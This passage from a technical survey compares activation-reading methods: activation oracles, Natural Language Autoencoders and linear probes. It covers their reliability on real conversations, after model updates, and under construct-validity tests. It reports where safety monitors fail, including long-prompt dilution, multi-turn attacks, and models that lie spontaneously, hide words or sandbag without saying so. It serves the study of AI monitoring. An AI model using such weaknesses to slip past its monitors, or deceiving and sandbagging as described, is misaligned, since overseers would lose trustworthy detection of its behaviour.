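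More training data helped, and so did more variety. Ten of twelve combinations of model and test had their best result with all three types of training data. In a comparison limited to 400,000 examples, a mixture that included predicting nearby words beat one without it on most tests, even though it contained fewer labelled questions. Using the full million examples was better still. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) later found that data quality matters too. Replacing the LatentQA questions with questions about the target model's upcoming reasoning raised the average score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With other changes, such as reading five layers at once, the score reached 0.435.

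### Reading the model or reading the text

A reader can succeed by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the reconstruction. It is well trained to do this, because over half of its training was predicting nearby words. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for this with 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a". The target model had written each phrase both when a problem was complete and when the problem lacked a necessary fact. The reader gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

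There is also some evidence that readers use more than the text. Jakkli and colleagues pushed the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The reader detected the change, but a language model given only the output did not.

For constructs that describe a text, a detector can legitimately get the right answer by reconstructing the text from the model's representations, but this is roundabout because the user could give the text to an ordinary language model. On AxBench, prompting a language model did almost as well as the best trained probes. Any detector that works from a description should beat this baseline or use less compute. Reading representations makes more sense for information that the text lacks, such as a word the model has learned to hide.

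### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Natural Language Autoencoders don't need questions or answers for their main stage of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in May 2026, train two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they minimise

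$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

Training still starts with labels. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text preceding each activation. Claude was asked to describe the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, so the verbaliser first learns Claude's view of what is worth mentioning.

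The researchers measured reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. This fraction rose from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. Scores also improved on five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information, though sometimes only slightly, as with the rise from 83% to 86% on classification questions about Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the descriptions probably did not rely on a hidden code shared by the two models.

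Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description mentions the construct a user cares about. In the same idealised case, there are 2,304 coordinates of variance 1 and two equally common classes whose means are 6 apart. The construct accounts for $6^2/4 = 9$ of the total variance of 2,313, or 0.4%. A description could omit it with almost no loss in reconstruction, even though the best linear probe would classify 99.9% of texts correctly. A rare construct contributes even less variance. The real verbaliser may still mention such a construct, but its objective barely rewards doing so.

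The descriptions can also contain false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any hypothesis by other means.

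The reconstructor can also turn text into a direction. The researchers took a description suggesting that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the descriptions have some connection to what the model does, but not whether such directions make good detectors.

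### How readers compare with probes

In the comparison on ten AxBench constructs, a reader scored 0.877 on all negatives, only slightly below the direction from the agent's sentences (0.892). On hard negatives, the reader scored 0.756 and the direction 0.856, which suggests that the reader relied more on topic and wording than the direction did. But the test wasn't quite fair to the reader, which received a single average over all the tokens, while the direction scored every token and kept the maximum. Bauer and colleagues found that readers do much better with several activations. They asked a reader why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, and its correctness rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of just the last one.

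Training a reader for particular tasks doesn't necessarily help it outperform a probe. Bauer and colleagues tried this on a set of narrow tasks and consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe. Jakkli and colleagues reported that a reader detected answers that gave in to a user's stated preference with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe. However, they measured the probe on its own training data, so the gap may not be real.

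The table compares the methods on where the meaning of the construct comes from and how much it costs to apply.

| Method | What decides which texts count | Cost after setup | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Labels from people or a language model | A weighted sum per token | The labelled texts |
| One-word direction | The target model's representation of the word | A weighted sum per token | The word |
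| Direction from an agent's sentences | The agent | A weighted sum per token | About 25 sentences |
| Question to a reader | The reader's training and prior knowledge | Another run of a similar-sized model for each question | The question |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | The verbaliser, then whoever reads its descriptions | About 500 generated tokens per activation | The descriptions |

Generating a 500-token description of one token takes about 4 trillion multiplications on a model the size of Llama-3-8B, roughly a billion times as many as a linear probe needs for one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. To measure whether a model thought it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens per transcript and had a language model grade each description. Those descriptions still come to around 25,000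 generated tokens per transcript.

Readers are also poorly calibrated. On one task, a reader answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 0.50, but Bauer and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 from the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". The reader ranked the texts well, and only its threshold was wrong. Users can often set the threshold with unlabelled text, though not from a description alone. If a construct is rare, nearly all ordinary texts are negatives, so a threshold that flags 1% of them has a false positive rate of about 1%. Users still need some positives to measure how many the detector misses.

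A reader's answer depends on how the user asks, whereas a linear probe gives the same score every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering readers and found that simple rewording moved scores by about 10% in either direction. Free-form answers also vary from one sample to the next, so users can screen them by checking whether samples agree. On a hidden-word task, Bauer and colleagues' reader was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised precision to 94.3%, but it left just 19.4% of cases and discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers.

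### Concepts a reader learns to miss

Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that a reader does worse when its training activations come from the model it will inspect. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained readers on activations from the original model or from one of these versions.

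In the setting where the effect was clearest, the reader trained on the original model named the hidden word exactly in 94% of cases. That was far above the 21% in the earlier test, probably in part because the activations came from the model's responses, which often contained hints. Readers trained on a model hiding a different word scored 71%, and those trained on a model hiding the same word scored 35%. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the reader trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the reader trained on "moon" did the reverse.

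A linear probe on the reader's own activations could still identify the word far more often than the one in five expected by chance. Undoing the reader's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the missing word. Perhaps the reader had learned to ignore the word, since a trace of it was present throughout training and it was rarely the answer to a question.

The experiment covered five words and one small model, and the effect was weaker in models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. The effect also doesn't always occur. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised a verbaliser from a model with a hidden aim, its descriptions still revealed that aim, though only at one of the two depths they tried. But a "No" from a reader is weak evidence unless someone has checked that it can output "Yes" when the construct is present, which again requires positive examples.

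### Whose definition the detector uses

Anthropic's summary of the work on Activation Oracles expresses the hope that readers will serve as probes "on demand", with the researcher only having to describe the property in words. But the scores then depend on how the reader interprets those words. Suppose two users ask whether a text shows ambition, but only one of them counts a clerk who merely daydreams about promotion as ambitious. They get identical scores, so every text on which they disagree is an error for one of them. If they disagree on a share $q$ of all texts, their error rates must average at least $q/2$, however good the reader is. With labelled examples, each user could have had a different detector.

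A fuller description reduces the disagreement if the reader follows it. An ordinary language model can probably apply a paragraph of conditions and exclusions to a text. We have less reason to expect this of the readers that Karvonen and colleagues trained, because their yes-or-no questions came from about 20 short templates per task. Wording effects of 10% also suggest that such readers respond to a question's phrasing as well as its meaning.

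Probes have the same problem when a language model labels their training data, as when GPT-4o supplied the working definition of "high-stakes" in the study discussed earlier. But a person can inspect, dispute and correct those labels before fitting the probe, whereas a reader applies its interpretation inside the network. This difference matters most for a construct that a user has just invented. It also matters a great deal for coercion, but hardly at all for "written in French", which everyone understands the same way.

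A reader may also draw conclusions that the target model has not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has identified several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. A reader could combine those facts and answer "Irish". That answer is right if the question "Is the user Irish?" is about the text but wrong if it is about what the model has inferred, and the wording doesn't specify which.

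Users can find some of these ambiguities by asking the same question in several ways and looking at the texts where the answers differ. Labelling these borderline texts themselves would show users what their description left out. They could then add the labelled texts to an agent's 25 sentences and use them all to fit an ordinary probe.

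## Do probes trained on written examples work on real conversations?

When an agent writes sentences for a new construct, they are meant to show it clearly. Real conversations wander between topics, and the construct may appear in one line of a long document. The training data therefore differs from the data the detector is used on, which researchers call a distribution shift. Its effects can't be measured by testing on held-out examples from the same source, because those examples share the training data's peculiarities.

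Real conversations usually differ in several ways from the synthetic examples used to train a probe. They are longer and cover different subjects. The monitored model also wrote some of the text, whereas people or another model wrote the training examples.

### High-stakes conversations

For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in two steps. It first generated pairs of situations, such as a class that discovers illegal chemical dumping and a class whose composting project is losing momentum. It then wrote what a person in each situation might say, varying the language, length and tone. Earlier, when the researchers asked for high-stakes texts directly, GPT-4o relied too much on particular words.

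The probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The test data came from six outside datasets, including chats, medical reports, records of agents using tools, and social media posts about mental health. The synthetic texts averaged 99 tokens, while the tool-use records averaged 804.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best. With $a_i$ as the activation of token $i$, the attention probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

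$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i e^{q^\top a_i}\, v^\top a_i}{\sum_i e^{q^\top a_i}}.$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. Softmax pooling uses one vector for both. Probes that used only the last token did worst, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets, with large differences between them. The probe scored 0.95 on chats with an assistant but did worse than almost every language model monitor on the mental health posts, where it flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" It also missed many high-stakes tool-use records. Checkervarty found the same weakness on tool use with newly generated training data. High-stakes probes averaged 0.82 on tool use and at least 0.96 on each of the other three kinds of data.

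The researchers compared the probes with language models that they had prompted to judge the stakes or fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probes beat models with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself worked better, although the paper gives its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language model caught 55%. The probes therefore still ranked real texts fairly well, but a user who can tolerate few false alarms would miss more than half of the high-stakes texts with even the best probe.

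The probe's advantage is that it needs only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs. This comparison applies only if Llama-3.3-70B is already processing the conversation. Running it up to layer 31 just for the probe would take more than three times as much computation as running the 8-billion-parameter monitor.

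A cascade combines a probe with a language model by sending the model only the texts with uncertain probe scores. The researchers forwarded the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of texts this way worked as well as using it on all of them. But half of the test texts were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic, where high-stakes texts are rare, the median text would be a clear negative. The researchers advise against using this selection rule in deployment.

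### One bad request in a million tokens

Google's probes for detecting cyber misuse had to handle prompts of up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their designs only on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times as much compute. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary or harmful requests.

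At this length, averaging dilutes the signal from a harmful request almost completely. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token in the prompt scores $-1$. The mean is 2 in a 200-token prompt but $-0.999$ in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the $-1$ a harmless prompt would score.

Attention pooling has the same problem, but it grows more slowly with prompt length. If each harmful token gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request receives 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt. Using the maximum token score causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts trigger a false alarm, compared with 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

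The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $s_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its weight. A single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm, and text outside the window can't dilute the request. They also tried MultiMax, which gives the probe several scoring vectors, takes each one's maximum over all tokens and adds up the results.

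| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
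| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention in windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also includes other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Windowed pooling reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3% without any long training examples. It helped less with attacks that build up over several turns. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so adding more of them might help.

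The new pooling rules gave no advantage on standard datasets where training and test texts came from the same source. With Gemma-2-9B, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, the same as the best new design. A user who compared designs only on held-out training data would have had no reason to prefer the one that works on long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues state that one variant of their probe outperformed every language model they tested. Their results don't support this, since the variant's weighted error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe is over 10,000 times cheaper, though, which is why they paired it with a prompted classifier. Their cascade uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

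$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if the score is at most } \tau_1,\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if it is between them},\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if it is at least } \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

A cascade with Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Forwarding 8% of prompts gave lower error than either method alone. The error bars were wide and overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

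### Text the monitored model writes itself

Researchers call text on-policy if the monitored model generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Developers often need off-policy examples because a model may rarely show the behaviour they want to detect. For example, they can write a lie into the assistant's turn and record the activations as the model reads it, but those activations may lack something that is present when the model generates a lie itself.

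According to Checkervarty, Nathalie Kirch and colleagues found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) that the way training data was generated mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response, and less for those defined by its surface form. This makes sense because a rude reply is rude whoever wrote it, so a probe can learn to detect rudeness from off-policy examples. But a false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, and copying its words into a conversation doesn't reproduce the intent behind them.

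Telling a model to lie produces on-policy text, but detectors that work on those lies can still do poorly on spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama-3.3-70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test were spontaneous. The rest followed an added instruction. A detector trained on-policy scored spontaneous lies higher than truthful responses to the same examples 72% of the time, and one trained off-policy did so 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. For instructed lies, the figures ranged from 90% to 100% across the models and detectors.

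The high overall score is what one would expect from this mixture. If a share $\pi_g$ of the positives belongs to group $g$, and all groups face the same negatives, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \pi_g\, \text{AUROC}_g .$$

Spontaneous lies make up 4.2% of the positives, so a detector that ranked instructed lies perfectly and spontaneous ones at random would score $0.958 \times 1 + 0.042 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98$.

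Probes transfer better from spontaneous examples to instructed ones than the reverse. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous cases than probes trained on such cases, and those meant to identify the type of deception did no better than chance. Spontaneous examples are harder to collect, but they seem to be more useful for training.

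Instructions can also leave evidence in the text that a probe picks up. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this by removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, AUROC was 0.89 with the evidence present but 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. Transcripts that contain the instruction are therefore a poor test of whether a probe can detect unspoken behaviour.

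Reader models also benefit somewhat from on-policy data. When Bauer and colleagues replaced web text with the target model's own reasoning in one part of a reader's training, the reader's benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.274.

### When the model changes

Developers regularly compress or fine-tune a model after fitting its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four constructs on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model and tested the unchanged probes at six layers, with five training samples each.

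Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, did little harm to the probes. At most 3.3% of probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC under any type of quantisation, and none fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA caused a drop of at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. About one probe in seven fell below 0.70 after fine-tuning.

The constructs differed a great deal. The table combines all the updates. "Refusal" here means telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them.

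| Construct | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% | −3.3 points |

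The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely fell after fine-tuning, but its recall at a strict threshold typically dropped by nearly 12 points. Its data came from simple templates, so real high-stakes probes may behave differently. Duan suggests that the personal-data probe was fragile because personal data is a narrow construct, represented along directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also directly retrained how the models handle personal data.

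The information usually survived. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the old direction had simply stopped matching the new activations. Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models, giving pairs of old activations $a_i$ and new activations $a_i'$, and fit a map $A$ such that

$$A a_i' \approx a_i .$$

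The old probe then scores $A a'$ instead of $a'$. All probes at a layer share the same map, so a user with hundreds of detectors needs only one map per layer.

The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan's lenient criterion required recovering only half the loss, but typical results were much better. Personal data probes returned to 0.85–0.86, about where they had started. The user has to keep the old model available to make the pairs, and should recheck the threshold afterwards because it can fail even when the AUROC is stable. Results from two small models aren't enough to show that the repair works after heavier retraining.

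### Personal data at Rakuten

A detector can keep working when the main model is updated if it reads a separate model that stays fixed. The Japanese technology company Rakuten does this to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the system with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B runs beside the main model, and a classifier labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

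Goodfire couldn't train on customers' messages without exposing the data it was trying to protect, so it used only synthetic training examples. The test included real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones. The system reads text in chunks of at most 128 tokens, so it avoids the long-input problem.

Classifiers on sparse autoencoder features lost less performance on real messages than classifiers on raw activations. This was surprising because Kantamneni and colleagues had found no average benefit from such features. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the larger shift between training and test data, the Japanese text and a smaller feature dictionary. The main comparison also used different types of classifier for the features and the activations. DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned language model, matched the feature-based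 classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when partial matches counted.

The classifier had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting Llama-3.1-8B directly. It cost 10 to 500 times less than larger models with comparable accuracy. This saving is far smaller than the millionfold saving for high-stakes probes because Rakuten has to run the extra model. Rakuten deployed the detector, which is good evidence that training on synthetic data can be enough to detect a construct that is visible in a few tokens.

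### Which constructs transfer, and what to test

Probes transfer best for constructs that a reader can recognise in the text. Probes for high-stakes situations and personal data, trained on synthetic text, still worked on real text, though less well. Probes transfer worst for spontaneous deception and unspoken sandbagging, because the training examples may not contain what defines those constructs.

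However, probes don't always transfer well even when the construct is visible. Anyone can check whether a reply follows an instruction, but instruction-following probes transferred poorly between kinds in the coverage test described earlier. Knowing the likely conversations also helps probes for some constructs more than others. Checkervarty's detailed prompt, which described those conversations, greatly improved instruction-following probes and raised high-stakes probes from 0.88 to 0.93 with 590 examples, but made almost no difference to probes for harmful replies.

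A user therefore needs real examples for testing even if all the training examples are synthetic. About 100 real positives are enough to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points. It is best to collect that many for each important kind of conversation, because a detector can have high average recall and still fail on one kind.

These positives can be hard to find. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the construct, a random sample would need about a million conversations to yield 100 of them. Labelling only the conversations that the detector scores highly takes less work, but it leaves out the positives the detector misses and so overstates recall. Users can instead insert known positives into real conversations at different positions, as Kramár and colleagues did with long prompts. This works for a harmful request but not for spontaneous deception, which the model has to produce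 itself.

The same test set should be run again after every fine-tuning of the monitored model, at the threshold actually in use.

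## Does an accurate probe measure the intended construct?

A coercion detector could rank every real conversation correctly and still measure something besides coercion. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves this with a small example. Let $T$ be 1 if a text contains the target construct and 0 if not. Let $N$ do the same for a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the construct but correlated with it in the data, such as a mention of money. Now compare two scores:

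$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N.$$

Suppose $T$ is 1 for coercive texts and 0 for all others, and $N$ is 1 for texts that mention money and 0 for all others. The score $T + 0.5N$ is then 1 or 1.5 for coercive texts and 0 or 0.5 for the rest. $T$ and $T + 0.5N$ both rank every coercive text above every non-coercive one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding a mention of money to a text that had none, without making it any more or less coercive, raises $T + 0.5N$ by 0.5 and leaves $T$ unchanged. The argument works for any weight on $N$ between 0 and 1.

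When the weight on $N$ is above 1, the ranking is no longer perfect, but the AUROC on the test data can still be high. Suppose the nuisance is a mention of money, which appears in 90% of coercive texts and 10% of the others. The score $T + 1.5N$ misranks a pair only if the coercive text doesn't mention money and the other text does. This happens in $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. If money is later mentioned in half of the texts in each class, 25% of pairs are misranked and the AUROC falls to 0.75. On the original data, even $N$ alone would reach 0.90.

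### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before probes existed, because they have no definitive measure of anxiety or intelligence to check a test against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness but not with career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

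One can treat validity as a matter of degree and put rough bounds on it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the definition of creativity excludes. Then at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a task that requires creativity, perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The share due to creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%.

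*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a sufficiently low correlation with measures of other constructs. Both matter because a score reflects the method as well as the construct. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were probably rating how much they liked each child overall.

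The source of a probe's training texts can affect what it learns to detect, so detectors trained on one language model's writing may activate on the same inputs.

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), writes that a measure can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up something irrelevant, as when a test of subject knowledge requires too much reading skill. Messick also argues that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. For instance, the instruction-following probe that had learned only to recognise refusals might be a valid measure of refusal.

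*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computing. One of its examples is software that selects US patients for extra medical care by predicting their future costs and treating those costs as a measure of need. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

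Each kind of evidence suggests a test for a probe.

| Evidence | What to find out | Test on a coercion probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the measurement is repeatable | Refit the probe with new samples and prompts, then compare scores |
| Content | Whether the score covers the whole construct | Test threats, blackmail and abuse of authority separately |
| Convergent | Whether the score follows the construct | Edit texts to add or remove coercion, or compare with a probe trained on another source |
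| Discriminant | Whether the score ignores other attributes | Edit only the mention of money, or compare equally coercive texts with and without it |
| Predictive | Whether the score predicts related facts absent from the labels | Check whether high-scoring conversations lead to more complaints |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on the score | Compare false alarms between groups of users |

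*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This definition fits the edit tests well, since they change the attribute and observe the score. But $T + 0.5N$ also meets the definition, because changing $T$ changes the score. A user who wants a pure measure of coercion therefore still needs discriminant evidence.

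### Probes with matched accuracy

Klein's study looks for that evidence by comparing many probes of nearly equal accuracy. It has four main settings:

- In restaurant reviews, the target is whether the reviewer liked the service and the nuisance is whether they liked the food.
- In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance is the person's gender.
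- In Amazon reviews, the target is negative sentiment and the nuisance is negation, meaning words such as "not" and "never".
- In a second test on Amazon reviews, the target is again negative sentiment but the nuisance is first-person language, such as "I" and "my".

Klein probed Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each of seven layers, he averaged the activations over tokens and fitted ten probes: one difference-in-means probe, five logistic regressions and four partial least squares probes, which combine a few directions that vary with the label. This gave 70 probes per setting and model, each fitted on three samples of 2,000 texts.

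Klein controlled how often target and nuisance agreed in the training data:

$$\rho = \Pr(N=1 \mid T=1) = \Pr(N=0 \mid T=0).$$

They are unrelated at $\rho = 0.5$ and agree in nine out of ten texts at $\rho = 0.9$. Klein also trained probes at $\rho = 0.7$.

The main measure is nuisance sensitivity,

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in score when an edit flips only } N}{\text{mean gap in score between the two target classes}},$$

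with the gap measured on data where target and nuisance are unrelated. A positive value means that the score moves in the direction the training correlation would suggest. For $T + 0.5N$ the sensitivity is 0.5. A value of 1 means that flipping the nuisance moves the score as far as a change of target class would.

Crowdworkers had already written the edits for the restaurant reviews. Klein used a language model to write the edits for the other settings. In biographies, it swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon reviews, it replaced short phrases, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails", or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

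Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which text was the edit or what it was meant to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that it left the target unchanged, did not reduce fluency and made no other major change in meaning. Except in the Amazon reviews, both judges also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed. For those reviews, Klein used a word list to check this, and the judges checked that the opinion was equally strong. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much scores move when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

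On restaurant reviews with human labels, 94% of the edits the judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all edits, but the judges also rejected half of the correct ones. When Klein planted reversed opinions in Amazon edits, at most 8% passed both judges.

The table shows results at $\rho = 0.9$. The ranges cover probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, to within 0.01.

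| Target and nuisance | Edits kept | Best AUROC, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Best AUROC, Gemma | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 41% of 210 | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.979 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.998 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | 58% of 1,427 | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.994 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | 68% of 1,083 | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.994 | 0.06–0.25 |

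For the most sensitive of the equivalent Qwen probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Including the rejected edits raises the restaurant figures but leaves the ranking of the probes much the same.

A user couldn't have found the better probes by comparing AUROC more carefully, because the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models. Convergent evidence didn't distinguish them either. Edits to the service opinion moved the score of every near-best restaurant probe by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, so all of them tracked service, whether or not they also tracked food.

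An additional test used online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. At $\rho = 0.9$, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, but they usually gave harmless comments about these groups higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither. This finding doesn't depend on the edited comments, most of which the judges rejected because swapping one group for another often changed what a comment claimed.

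### Why the training data matters

A simple model shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose that the target adds a vector $u$ to the activation and the nuisance adds $v$, so that $x = Tu + Nv$ plus noise. The nuisance is present in a share $\rho$ of positives and $1-\rho$ of negatives, so the difference in means is

$$w = u + (2\rho - 1)v.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the difference in means is $u + 0.8v$. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length 1, flipping the target changes the score by 1 and flipping the nuisance changes it by 0.8, so the nuisance sensitivity is 0.8. At $\rho = 0.5$, the difference in means is $u$, and the sensitivity is zero. Klein's simulations, which included noise and other types of probe, gave sensitivities of about 0.75 and 0, respectively.

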